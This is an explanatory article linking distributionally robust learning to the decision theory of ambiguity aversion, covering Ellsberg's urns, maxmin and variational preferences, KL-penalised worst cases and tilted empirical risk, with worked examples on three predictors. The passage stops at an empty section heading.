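# Distributionally robust learning and the decision theory of ambiguity aversion

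## What are distributionally robust learning and ambiguity aversion?

Distributionally robust learning is a family of methods for training a model to perform acceptably under the worst of many possible data distributions, not only the one seen in training. Ambiguity aversion is the tendency of many people to prefer betting on known odds over unknown odds, even when the unknown odds could be just as good. Statisticians and operations researchers developed the first subject, and economists and decision theorists developed the second. Both subjects distinguish risk, where the decision-maker knows the probabilities of the outcomes, from ambiguity, where the probabilities are uncertain, and both use a worst case over a set of probability distributions.

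### Training on the average

A loss function scores each prediction of a model with a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Ideally a developer would choose the model with the lowest expected loss under the distribution that generates the data, but in practice the developer only has a sample from it. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) treats that sample as though it were the whole distribution. It gives each of the n observations the weight 1/n and selects the model with the lowest average loss:

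$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,z_i)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, z<sub>i</sub> for the i-th observation and ℓ for the loss. "Risk" in the name is the statistician's term for expected loss and does not imply that anyone knows the true probabilities.

Suppose a developer must choose among three predictors, and the data come from three conditions, such as three kinds of weather for a camera on a car. Condition 1 accounts for 0.6 of the training data, condition 2 for 0.3 and condition 3 for 0.1. Each predictor has a fixed loss in each condition.

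| Predictor | Condition 1 (0.6) | Condition 2 (0.3) | Condition 3 (0.1) | Training average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 9 | 2.1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2.7 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

The average loss for A is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 9 = 2.1, the lowest of the three, so ERM selects A. Predictor A has a high loss in condition 3, but condition 3 is rare in the training data and so has little effect on the average. The choice depends on the training frequencies, which may differ from the frequencies in use because a finite sample may misstate the true frequencies or because the frequencies may change after training. If condition 3 rose to 0.4 of the cases, with conditions 1 and 2 shrinking in proportion to 0.4 and 0.2, the average loss would rise to 4.4 for A but only to 3.8 for B.

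### Training on the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the single distribution with a set of them, the ambiguity set 𝒬, and solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta,Z)\big]$$

For each model, the inner step finds the distribution in 𝒬 that gives the highest expected loss. The outer step selects the model whose worst-case loss is lowest. Different models can have different worst distributions because the maximisation comes after the choice of model. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2024), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, compare this to a game in which the player moves first and a malignant Nature then always moves against them.

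Suppose the ambiguity set contains every distribution in which condition 3 has a frequency between 0.1 and 0.4 and conditions 1 and 2 keep their two-to-one ratio. A and B both have their highest expected losses when that frequency is 0.4, at 4.4 for A and 3.8 for B. C has a loss of 5.0 under every distribution, so B is the robust choice. A would still be the robust choice if the upper limit were below 0.25, and C would be if it were above about 0.73.

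The decision therefore depends heavily on the ambiguity set. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) place DRO between two older methods in their review, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. When the set contains only the true distribution, the problem reduces to stochastic optimisation, which minimises expected cost under known probabilities. When the set contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, it reduces to robust optimisation, which ignores probabilities and guards against the worst single outcome. In the table, a set containing only the training frequencies gives the ERM choice, A. The set of all distributions over the three conditions gives C, whose largest loss is 5, compared with 9 for A and 6 for B.

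Early ambiguity sets contained every distribution with a given mean, variance or other moments. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets also contain distributions that enough data would rule out. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) recounts that researchers therefore turned to neighbourhoods around a reference distribution, usually the empirical distribution of the data. A neighbourhood of radius zero contains only the reference distribution.

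A *divergence ball* contains every distribution whose divergence from the reference is below a limit. A divergence, such as the KL divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. A KL ball around the empirical distribution can include distributions that give rare training examples more weight, but none that give weight to cases absent from the data.

A *Wasserstein ball* contains every distribution that can be reached from the reference by moving probability between points, with a limit on the total movement, which grows with both the amount of probability moved and the distance. Probability can move to new points, so the ball includes distributions with inputs that never occurred in training, such as slightly altered images.

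*Group mixtures.* The developer divides the data into groups beforehand and allows every mixture of the group distributions, whatever the weights. Expected loss is linear in the weights, so it reaches its maximum when one group has all the weight. The objective in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) is therefore the loss of the worst group.

If the three conditions are the groups, this last construction allows every distribution over them and again selects C. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) combines the constructions. It puts a ball around each group's empirical distribution, and its objective takes the worst case inside each ball before taking the worst mixture of groups. The balls allow for the possibility that the data misrepresent a group's own distribution, which can easily happen when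 the group has few examples.

### Acts, states and expected utility

Decision theory also uses tables of this kind. Since Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the standard table has had the available acts as rows, the possible states of the world as columns, and the outcomes in the cells. In an example from Thoma's introduction to the subject, the acts are living on a boat and staying in one's home town, and the states are that the boat is seaworthy and that it is not. An act is a rule that assigns an outcome, or consequence, to each state, so a predictor is an act. A's loss profile, the list of its losses in each state, is (1, 2, 9), and a low loss corresponds to a high utility.

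The theorist then asks how a person's preferences among acts must look if the person is to count as maximising expected utility. In the version due to Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann (1963), consequences can be mixed, as when a coin toss settles which of two outcomes the person gets. Three conditions carry most of the weight:

- the person can rank any two acts, and the ranking is transitive;
- an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall;
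- the ranking obeys the independence axiom.

The independence axiom says that if a person prefers act f to act g, the person also prefers a mixture of f with any third act h to the same mixture of g with h:

$$f\succ g\ \Longrightarrow\ \delta f+(1-\delta)h\ \succ\ \delta g+(1-\delta)h,\qquad 0<\delta<1$$

Together with two technical conditions, these guarantee that there is a utility function and exactly one probability distribution over the states such that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The theorist derives the probabilities from the person's preferences instead of assuming them.

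ERM satisfies independence because an average under one fixed distribution is linear. If a coin toss decides whether A or C handles each case, the loss profile of the mixture is (3, 3.5, 7) and its training average is 3.55, halfway between 2.1 and 5.0. The same mixture of B and C averages 3.85. Mixing in C therefore halves the gap between A and B but cannot reverse it. A worst case is not linear, since a mixture can have a different worst distribution from either of its parts.

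Bariletto and colleagues call a person who satisfies all these conditions ambiguity-neutral. Such a person may know almost nothing about the states but still acts on one precise probability for each, as confidently as on the odds of a fair die.

### Ellsberg's two urns

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described a case in which many people do not act this way. Urn I holds 100 balls, of which an unknown number, from 0 to 100, are red and the rest are black. Urn II holds exactly 50 red and 50 black balls. A bet on a colour pays $100 if the ball drawn is that colour and nothing otherwise.

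Most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn. But when the colour is fixed and they must choose the urn, the majority prefers Urn II to Urn I, whether the colour is red or black. Some are indifferent throughout, and a small minority prefers Urn I, the unknown urn, for both colours.

Suppose that someone with the majority's preferences assigns a probability p to drawing red from Urn I. Preferring Urn II when betting on red implies p < 0.5. The probability of drawing black from Urn I is 1 − p, so preferring Urn II when betting on black implies 1 − p < 0.5, or p > 0.5, which contradicts the first inequality. The minority's preferences lead to the same contradiction with the inequalities reversed. Risk aversion cannot explain either pattern, because every bet has the same two payoffs and a change in the utility of money affects all the bets alike.

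The majority's preferences also violate the independence axiom. Let r be the bet on red from Urn I, b the bet on black from Urn I, and k the bet on either colour from Urn II, which gives an even chance of $100 whatever Urn I contains. The majority prefers k to both r and b.

1. Since k is better than r, independence makes a half-and-half mixture of k and b better than a half-and-half mixture of r and b.
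2. Since k is better than b, independence makes k, which is the same as a mixture of k with itself, better than the half-and-half mixture of k and b.
3. By transitivity k is better than the half-and-half mixture of r and b.

But that mixture means tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on in Urn I. The coin gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is the same as k, and the axiom implies that k is better than itself.

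Tossing a coin to choose between two bets on Urn I, each with unknown odds, gives a bet with known odds, because each bet does well exactly where the other does badly. Economists have come to define ambiguity aversion as a taste for this kind of hedge, meaning that a person who is indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. Ellsberg never let people choose both the urn and the colour. He remarked that if they could, as in some of the statistician Howard Raiffa's experiments with students, they might toss a coin for the colour and answer differently.

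A worst case over a set of probabilities does fit the majority's choices. If p could lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the lowest expected payoff of a bet on Urn I is $30 for either colour, while a bet on Urn II is worth $50. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for preferences of this form, called maxmin expected utility. The worst case has to be taken over probabilities rather than payoffs. Every bet can pay nothing, so a person who looked only at the worst payoff would be indifferent among them. Ellsberg used the same reasoning on a companion example to reject the pure minimax rule as an explanation. DRO likewise takes the worst case over probability distributions, whereas robust optimisation takes it over outcomes.

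Ellsberg relied on answers to hypothetical questions and ran no controlled experiment, though he reported that an almost identical experiment by the economist John Chipman gave strong support. He also asked people to imagine a sample from Urn I, say one red ball and one black. They would then pay somewhat more for a bet on that urn, but still much less than for a bet on Urn II. Ellsberg thought ambiguity depended on how much information a person has, what kind it is, how reliable it is and whether it agrees. Ambiguity can therefore be high even when information is plentiful, if the sources conflict. His examples included the results of research and development and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. He found the behaviour deliberate and orderly. In his account, people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, but they don't really expect the worst,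 so he did not attribute the behaviour to pessimism. Whether it is also rational has been disputed ever since.

### Two literatures

The distinction between risk and ambiguity goes back at least to 1921, when John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight each published a book that drew it. DRO began in 1958, when the economist Herbert Scarf worked out how many units a newsvendor should order to maximise worst-case expected profit when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Rahimian and Mehrotra credit the name "distributionally robust optimisation" to a 2010 paper by Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye. Researchers began using neighbourhoods around the empirical distribution a few years later.

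Bariletto and colleagues write that the two fields developed in parallel, largely without contact, and that links between them had "primarily been noted in passing", often with a narrow focus on Gilboa and Schmeidler. The survey by Kuhn and colleagues fits this description. Its introduction has a paragraph on Ellsberg, presents maxmin expected utility as a theoretical underpinning of DRO, and lists findings from psychology and neuroscience on people's dislike of ambiguity, before turning to duality and algorithms. The word "underpinning" is hard to defend as history, since Scarf solved the newsvendor's problem three years before Ellsberg's paper and three decades before the maxmin axioms.

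## Is an ambiguity set the same thing as a set of priors?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) and maxmin expected utility use the same calculation, but a developer chooses the ambiguity set in DRO, while a theorist infers the set of priors in maxmin expected utility from a person's preferences. Those preferences also cover many acts that no trained model can reproduce.

### The Gilboa–Schmeidler theorem

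Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, started from Ellsberg's two urns and supposed that a person has too little information about the unknown urn to settle on one prior. Their theorem, published in a journal in 1989, identifies exactly the preferences that rank acts by their lowest expected utility over a set of priors.

The setting is Anscombe and Aumann's, in which the consequences are lotteries and a mixture of two acts mixes them state by state. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state. The theorem has six axioms:

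1. *Weak order.* The person can rank any two acts, and the ranking is transitive.
2. *Certainty independence.* The person prefers f to g if and only if the person prefers a mixture of f with a constant act to the same mixture of g with that constant act.
3. *Continuity.* If f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture of them is worse.
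4. *Monotonicity.* An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
5. *Uncertainty aversion.* If the person is indifferent between f and g, every mixture of the two is at least as good as f.
6. *Non-degeneracy.* The person strictly prefers some act to some other act.

All the axioms except certainty independence and uncertainty aversion are standard. Expected utility uses a stronger independence axiom, in which the third act in the mixture can be any act. Gilboa and Schmeidler thought that people can picture a mixture with a constant more easily than a mixture with an arbitrary act, and so are less likely to reverse a preference after making one. They objected that the stronger axiom ignores hedging. An act that varies across states can make up for the bad states of f or g, but a constant act cannot, because it does equally well in every state.

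One step in deriving the contradiction in Ellsberg's example was to mix both sides of a preference with a bet on black from the unknown urn. That bet is not constant, so certainty independence does not justify the step, and the contradiction no longer follows.

The theorem states that a preference satisfies the first five axioms if and only if there is a utility function u and a non-empty, closed and convex set 𝒞 of probability distributions over states such that

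$$f\succsim g\iff \min_{P\in\mathcal{C}}\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]\ \ge\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{C}}\mathbb{E}_P[u(g)]$$

The utility function is unique up to the choice of unit and zero point. If the sixth axiom also holds, 𝒞 is unique too. Lotteries make mixtures easy to define, but the decision rule does not depend on them. In 1999, Ozdenoren and co-authors completed an axiomatisation of the same rule for Savage's acts, without lotteries as outcomes.

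### Why the axioms give a minimum

The proof first assigns a value to every act. For constant acts, certainty independence is the same as ordinary independence, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives the utility function u. Any other act lies between the best and the worst of its outcomes, and by continuity some mixture of those two outcomes is as good as the act. The utility of that mixture is the act's value. By monotonicity, this value depends only on the list b of the act's utilities in each state, so it can be written I(b).

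The two distinctive axioms then restrict this function. Certainty independence has two consequences. Multiplying every utility by a positive number multiplies the value by the same number, and adding a constant c to every utility adds c to the value:

$$I(kb)=k\,I(b),\qquad I(b+c)=I(b)+c$$

Uncertainty aversion gives

$$I\big(\tfrac12 a+\tfrac12 b\big)\ \ge\ \tfrac12 I(a)+\tfrac12 I(b)$$

If a and b have the same value, this is the axiom itself. If a has the higher value, one can add a constant to b to make their values equal, apply the axiom, and then remove the constant.

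This last property makes I concave, so I is the minimum of the planes that touch it from above. Because I scales with its argument, the planes pass through the origin, so each is a weighted sum of the utilities in the different states. Monotonicity makes the weights non-negative, and the rule for added constants makes them sum to one. Each plane is therefore an expected utility under some probability distribution, and I is the lowest of these expected utilities.

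Gilboa and Schmeidler construct the planes with a separation theorem. For each list b with a positive value, they find a distribution under which the expected utility of b equals I(b) and the expected utility of any other list is at least its own value. The set 𝒞 is the smallest closed convex set that contains all these distributions. It is unique because if two closed convex sets differ, some act has a different minimum expected utility over each, so they cannot represent the same preferences.

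### From utility to loss

To obtain DRO from this, let the utility of an outcome be the negative of its loss. The highest minimum of expected utility is then the lowest maximum of expected loss, with the sign reversed:

$$\max_{\theta}\min_{Q\in\mathcal{C}}\mathbb{E}_Q[-\ell(\theta,Z)]\;=\;-\min_{\theta}\max_{Q\in\mathcal{C}}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)]$$

The substitution requires the loss to measure how bad outcomes are, not just rank them. A developer who minimises worst-case squared error acts as though a guaranteed squared error of 5 were as bad as an even chance of 0 or 10. A developer who minimises absolute error ranks individual errors in the same order but has a different utility function, and may choose a different model even with the same ambiguity set. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) avoids the substitution by stating the axioms directly for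 preferences over loss functions. In that framework too, certainty independence distinguishes criteria that take a plain worst case over a set from criteria that penalise implausible distributions.

Suppose that the developer choosing among predictors A, B and C thinks that the frequency t of condition 3 could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.3. Conditions 1 and 2 share the remainder in the ratio 2 to 1. The expected losses are

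$$A:\ \tfrac43(1-t)+9t,\qquad B:\ \tfrac73(1-t)+6t,\qquad C:\ 5$$

| Predictor | t = 0.05 | t = 0.1 (training) | t = 0.3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.72 | 2.10 | 3.63 | 3.63 |
| B | 2.52 | 2.70 | 3.43 | 3.43 |
| C | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The losses of A and B both rise with t, so both are worst at t = 0.3, and B is the maxmin choice. A has a lower loss than B at the training frequency, but its loss is 0.2 higher at t = 0.3.

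The predictors also illustrate the axioms. C is a constant act. If each case goes to C with probability two-thirds, and otherwise to A or B, the worst-case loss is 4.54 with A and 4.48 with B. B still leads, by a third of the original gap, as certainty independence requires. A new predictor D, with losses (4, 4, 0), does badly in the common conditions and perfectly in condition 3. Its worst case is t = 0.05, with a loss of 3.8, so on its own it ranks below both A and B. But when D handles two-thirds of the cases, the worst-case loss is 3.11 with A in the remaining third and 3.37 with B, so the preference reverses. D hedges A well because A is weak in condition 3, where D is strong. A mixture of A and D is also better than B alone.

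### Two dictionaries

Translating a learning problem into decision theory requires deciding what counts as a state. So far, the state has been the case the model is applied to, a translation we can call the *data-point dictionary*. Bariletto and colleagues use a different translation, which could be called the *distribution dictionary*. They take the state to be the unknown distribution p that generates the cases, so a model is an act that maps each p to the model's expected loss under p, which they write R<sub>p</sub>(θ).

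| | Data-point dictionary | Distribution dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| State | A data point z | A distribution p over data points |
| Act | z ↦ ℓ(θ, z) | p ↦ R<sub>p</sub>(θ) |
| Prior | A distribution over data points | A distribution over distributions |
| State in the example | Condition 1, 2 or 3 | The frequency t |

Under the distribution dictionary, the direct analogue of maxmin expected utility would take a worst case over a set of priors Q, each of which is itself a distribution over distributions. Bariletto and colleagues show that this extra layer is unnecessary. Expected loss is linear in the data distribution, so averaging the expected losses gives the same number as computing the loss under the averaged distribution:

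$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\big[R_p(\theta)\big]=R_{p_Q}(\theta),\qquad p_Q=\int p\,Q(dp)$$

For example, suppose Q gives probability one half to t = 0.05 and one half to t = 0.3. The average of A's two expected losses is (1.72 + 3.63)/2, or about 2.68, which is also A's expected loss at the average frequency, t = 0.175. Any average of frequencies between 0.05 and 0.3 also lies in that range, so the worst-case expected losses over all such Q are still 3.63 for A, 3.43 for B and 5 for C. The choice of dictionary therefore doesn't affect plain worst cases.

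The equality no longer holds if a curved function is applied between the two averages. For example, squaring the losses under the same Q gives large losses extra weight. Under the data-point dictionary, the squaring applies to the loss in each condition. At t = 0.175 the average squared loss is 15.8 for A and 11.0 for B, so B is better. Under the distribution dictionary, it applies to the expected loss at each t, and the averages are 8.1 for A and 9.1 for B, so A is better. A has a very high loss in one condition, but its expected losses at the two frequencies are only 1.72 and 3.63, so squaring them raises its average less. Bariletto and colleagues propose a training objective of the second kind, a version of the smooth ambiguity model. For such objectives, the developer must specify which kind of variation the curve should penalise.

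The dictionaries also differ in whether their states can be observed. People can bet on which condition the next case will belong to and settle the bet afterwards, but nobody directly observes a data distribution. Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, point out that decision theorists who want to infer beliefs from choices typically ask for "verifiable" states. Hansen and Sargent themselves take the state to be the parameter of a statistical model, even though such parameters usually remain hidden forever, because econometricians are concerned with uncertainty about parameters. Preferences over acts defined on those states are harder to elicit, so the theorem's derivation of a set of priors from choices becomes more hypothetical.

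Gilboa and Schmeidler had already suggested a reading close to this. If 𝒞 is the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem, their axioms lead to Abraham Wald's minimax criterion, which he recommended for cases where no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it. The analogy remained informal for some time. *Ambiguity and robust statistics* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2013) gives conditions under which the maxmin approach of decision theory and the minimax approach of robust statistics are equivalent.

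### Deriving the set and assuming it

The theorem starts from all the preferences and derives the set from them. In the example, a theorist could recover the developer's set from the values of a few acts. A bet that pays one unit of utility in condition 3 is worth 0.05, its lowest expected utility, and a bet that pays one unit outside condition 3 is worth 0.7. These two values determine the range of t.

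Bets of this kind do not fully determine the set of priors. The distribution (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) respects the upper and lower probability of every event, but it is not in the set, because its first two frequencies are in the ratio 2.4 to 1. Excluding it requires an act with three different utilities, such as (−1, 2, 0). That act has expected utility 0 under every distribution in the set and −0.1 under the extra distribution, so a person who values it at 0 cannot have the extra distribution among their priors. Gilboa and Schmeidler note more generally that a set of priors can be smaller than the set of all distributions that respect its lower probabilities.

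In DRO the inference goes the other way. The developer writes down the distributions that are, as Kuhn and colleagues put it, consistent with the available structural or statistical information, and then computes the worst case. Because the theorem holds in both directions, the resulting ranking satisfies the axioms, but so would the ranking from any other non-empty set. A developer who replaced the range 0.05 to 0.3 with 0 to 1 would still satisfy the axioms, and would choose C. The axioms therefore support taking a worst case over some set, but not over any particular one. Whether data or the developer's attitude should determine the set's size needs a separate argument.

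A little information is also lost, because the theorem's set is convex and an ambiguity set need not be. For example, the developer may consider only two scenarios, t = 0.05 and t = 0.3. *Robust Asset-Liability Management* (2023) deals with the same mismatch in a problem about financial shocks, where each initial prior puts probability one on a single shock. The paper adds every other probability distribution over the permitted shocks and proves that the maxmin problem does not change. Expected value is linear in the prior, so its minimum is still at one of the original priors. For DRO, this means that the two scenarios give the same objective as the whole interval between them, so nobody could tell from the choice of predictor which the developer had in mind.

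The boundary of the set has a larger practical effect. A frequency of 0.30 counts in full, while 0.31 is ignored. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) describes maxmin as the criterion of someone who posits a set of models and has no concern that all of them may be wrong. If condition 3 made up half the cases, B's expected loss would be 4.17, above the worst case of 3.43 calculated over the set. Penalised worst-case criteria make this cutoff gradual.

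The theorem describes one set of preferences at one time, whereas the developer builds a new ambiguity set whenever more data arrive. None of the six axioms connects the set built from a thousand observations with the set built from two thousand. Andrews and colleagues handle data by making them part of the state, so that the researcher ranks whole decision rules, which map possible data sets to actions. This differs from recomputing an ambiguity set around each new sample.

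### Ranking all acts and ranking a few

The theorem assumes that the person can rank every act, including acts that will never be available. DRO ranks only the loss profiles that a model in the chosen class can produce. Andrews and colleagues defend the larger ranking as normal practice, because feasible sets are often so restricted that it is easier to characterise preferences over a large menu and then apply them to the few feasible options. They note that constant losses, on which certainty independence depends, often do not exist in estimation. Under squared error, an estimator's loss generally varies with the true value, though Predictor C is an exception. A more realistic constant act would be an option to abstain for a fixed loss, and Andrews and colleagues cite an estimation problem in which a researcher can do that.

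A developer's choices give less information about the priors when the menu is restricted. With the original three predictors, the developer ranks B first, A second and C third. Any range of t with an upper limit between 0.25 and about 0.48 gives that order. If the developer also ranked random mixtures of the three, those rankings would determine the upper limit exactly but not the lower limit, because none of these predictors has a loss that falls as t rises. The developer might even have a single prior, t = 0.3. So even a complete record of the developer's preferences within the class may not establish that the developer is using a set of priors.

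Uncertainty aversion is a condition on mixtures, and Hansen and Sargent observe that a decision-maker can create mixtures by randomising between decisions. A further drawback is that DRO problems usually consider only definite choices, as Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016) point out in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, and so rule out this kind of hedging. In one of their examples, a manager must select one of five projects whose chances of success are ambiguous. The best single project has a worst-case expected value of $0.50 million. Choosing at random among three of the projects, with probabilities of 47%, 30% and 23%, raises this to $1.48 million. They prove that for any ambiguity-averse criterion with a mild continuity property, a random choice does strictly better than every definite one in some decision problem.

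The same thing happens in the table once D is available. A developer who must deploy a single predictor chooses B, with a worst-case loss of 3.43, although sending a third of the cases to A and the rest to D would reduce it to 3.11. The gap arises because the set of available predictors is limited. If the loss is convex in the prediction and the model class contains the average of any two of its members, averaging their predictions does at least as well in every state as choosing between them at random, so the developer gains nothing by randomizing. Many model classes used in machine learning do not contain these averages. For instance, the average of two neural networks' outputs is generally not the output of another network of the same size.

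The benefit of randomising also depends on timing. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's setting, the state comes first and the lottery afterwards, so the worst distribution cannot depend on how the coin lands. In the example, the same t applies to both A and D. If t could depend on the coin, it would be 0.3 whenever A handled the case and 0.05 whenever D did, and the mixture's worst-case loss would be 3.74, which is worse than B's. If an opponent can see which predictor is running, a developer cannot rely on randomising as a hedge, even if the developer's preferences satisfy all six axioms.

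## What does a KL penalty on the worst case imply about preferences?

Maxmin expected utility takes the worst case over a set of distributions, while a penalised worst case is taken over all distributions, with a larger penalty subtracted from the loss under less plausible ones. The penalty is usually proportional to the KL divergence from a reference distribution. Unlike under maxmin, multiplying every loss by ten can change which model is best, which matters for training.

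### Variational preferences

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, identified the preferences that take this form, which they called variational preferences. In terms of losses, a person with such preferences chooses the model with the lowest value of

$$V(\theta)=\sup_{Q}\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)]-c(Q)\big\}$$

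The convex function c gives each distribution a penalty from zero to infinity, and its lowest value is zero. The utility function captures the person's attitude to risk, and c their attitude to ambiguity. Lower penalties mean more ambiguity aversion, because they let the worst case move further toward unfavorable distributions. If c is zero inside an ambiguity set and infinite outside it, the criterion is maxmin expected utility. If c is infinite for every distribution but one, the criterion is expected utility.

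The axioms are those of Gilboa and Schmeidler, with a weaker form of certainty independence. Suppose a person prefers a mixture of f with a constant act to the same mixture of g with that constant. Under the weaker axiom, the preference must hold if another constant replaces the first in the same proportions, but it may change if the proportions change.

Under certainty independence, adding a constant to an act's utilities adds the same constant to its value, and multiplying the utilities by a positive number multiplies the value by that number. The weaker axiom keeps only the rule for adding constants. The value is still a minimum of planes, but the planes no longer have to pass through the origin. Each plane is the expected utility under a distribution Q plus an intercept, which is the penalty c(Q).

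### From the KL penalty to a logarithm

In 2001 Hansen and Sargent proposed the penalty λ KL(Q‖P), where P is the reference distribution and λ is a positive number. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, Strzalecki (2011) describes a person with these multiplier preferences as having a best guess P but not fully trusting it. A higher λ means more trust in P, and as λ goes to infinity the criterion approaches expected loss under P.

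The KL divergence is the average under Q of log(Q(z)/P(z)), and it is infinite if Q gives positive probability to states that have zero probability under P. With this penalty, the supremum has a closed form. L(z) denotes a model's loss in state z.

1. Let M be the reference average of the exponentiated loss, and use it to define a new distribution Q*:

$$M=\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{L/\lambda}\big],\qquad Q^*(z)=\frac{P(z)\,e^{L(z)/\lambda}}{M}$$

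2. Taking logarithms gives log(Q*(z)/P(z)) = L(z)/λ − log M.
3. For any Q, log(Q/P) is the sum of log(Q/Q*) and log(Q*/P). Averaging this under Q gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^*)+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-\log M$$

4. Multiplying by λ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\lambda\log M-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^*)$$

5. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The right-hand side is therefore largest at Q = Q*, and

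$$\sup_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\big\}=\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{L/\lambda}\big]$$

M must be finite for the argument to work, as it is whenever the losses are bounded. Strzalecki cites a 1997 book by Paul Dupuis and Richard Ellis for the formula. Q* is the *exponentially tilted* distribution, obtained by multiplying each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to one.

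When P is the empirical distribution, the right-hand side becomes

$$\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\ell(\theta,z_i)/\lambda}\Big)$$

Machine-learning researchers know this objective as *tilted empirical risk minimisation* and usually write t for 1/λ. A developer who trains with it is solving a robust problem with a KL penalty, even without thinking about other distributions. Each training example's gradient is weighted by Q*, so examples with higher losses count for more.

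The logarithm does not affect the ranking, so the objective also ranks models the way an expected-utility maximiser with exponential utility would. In finance the same formula is the entropic risk measure, a convex risk measure, and in reinforcement learning it appears with KL penalties on policies.

### The three predictors

Predictors A, B and C have loss profiles (1, 2, 9), (2, 3, 6) and (5, 5, 5), and the reference distribution is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). At λ = 1, the value of A is log(0.6e + 0.3e² + 0.1e⁹), or 6.70.

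| λ | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (training average) | 2.10 | 2.70 | 5.00 | A |
| 10 | 2.43 | 2.78 | 5.00 | A |
| 1 | 6.70 | 3.93 | 5.00 | B |
| 0.3 | 8.31 | 5.31 | 5.00 | C |

The choice moves from A to B when λ falls below about 5.2, and from B to C when it falls below about 0.43. At λ = 1, the worst-case distribution for A puts 99.5% of the weight on condition 3, because A's loss there is high enough to outweigh the penalty. The one for B puts 79% there. C has the same loss in every condition, so its worst case is the reference distribution.

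When λ is small, the worst-case distribution puts almost all its weight on the condition with the highest loss. Here that is condition 3, which has a reference probability of 0.1, so the penalty is λ log 10, or 0.69 at λ = 0.3. This lowers the worst-case loss from 9 to 8.31 for A and from 6 to 5.31 for B.

The penalised value also limits the loss under distributions other than the worst one. As Andrews and colleagues point out, V is a supremum, so for every Q

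$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\le V(L)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$$

When condition 3 makes up half the cases, B's expected loss is 4.17, which exceeds its maxmin value. The divergence from the reference is 0.51, so at λ = 1 the bound on B's expected loss is 4.44. The guarantee weakens gradually with distance from the reference instead of ending at the edge of a set.

### Multiplying every loss by ten

Suppose that λ stays at 1 but every loss in the table becomes ten times as large. The values are now 87.7 for A, 57.7 for B and 50 for C, so the developer switches from B to C. For any positive k,

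$$V_\lambda(kL)=k\,V_{\lambda/k}(L)$$

With a KL penalty, multiplying the losses by ten has the same effect on the ranking of models as dividing the penalty weight λ by ten. Under maxmin with a fixed set of distributions, it makes every model's value ten times as large, so the ranking stays the same.

Whether the switch makes sense depends on why the losses grew. If the developer has only changed the unit of measurement, λ should change with it, because λ is in the same units as the loss. Strzalecki's uniqueness result shows that multiplying the utility function and λ by the same positive number leaves the preference unchanged. But if the same errors now do ten times as much damage, λ should stay the same, and the person becomes more cautious because the stakes are higher. A developer who rescales a loss for numerical convenience but forgets to rescale λ accidentally makes the objective more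 cautious if the loss was scaled up, or less cautious if it was scaled down.

Strzalecki also shows how to measure λ from choices, using Ellsberg's urns. A bet on the known urn reveals the curvature of a person's utility function, and a bet on the unknown urn then reveals λ. Suppose that utility is linear in money and that the person values a $100 bet on the known urn at $50 but the same bet on the unknown urn at only $38. If the reference distribution gives each colour an even chance, λ is about $100.

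Under the multiplier criterion with λ = $100, a bet on the unknown urn that pays $1,000 is worth only about $69, compared with $500 for the same bet on the known urn. No prize can raise the unknown bet's value above λ log 2, also about $69, because that is the penalty for assuming the bet is certain to lose. A maxmin person who thinks the chance of winning could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 would value the unknown bet at $300, or at $30 if the prize were $100. A utility function that flattens as wealth grows makes the multiplier prediction less extreme, but experiments with several prize sizes could still distinguish the two criteria.

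### Which axiom gives which penalty

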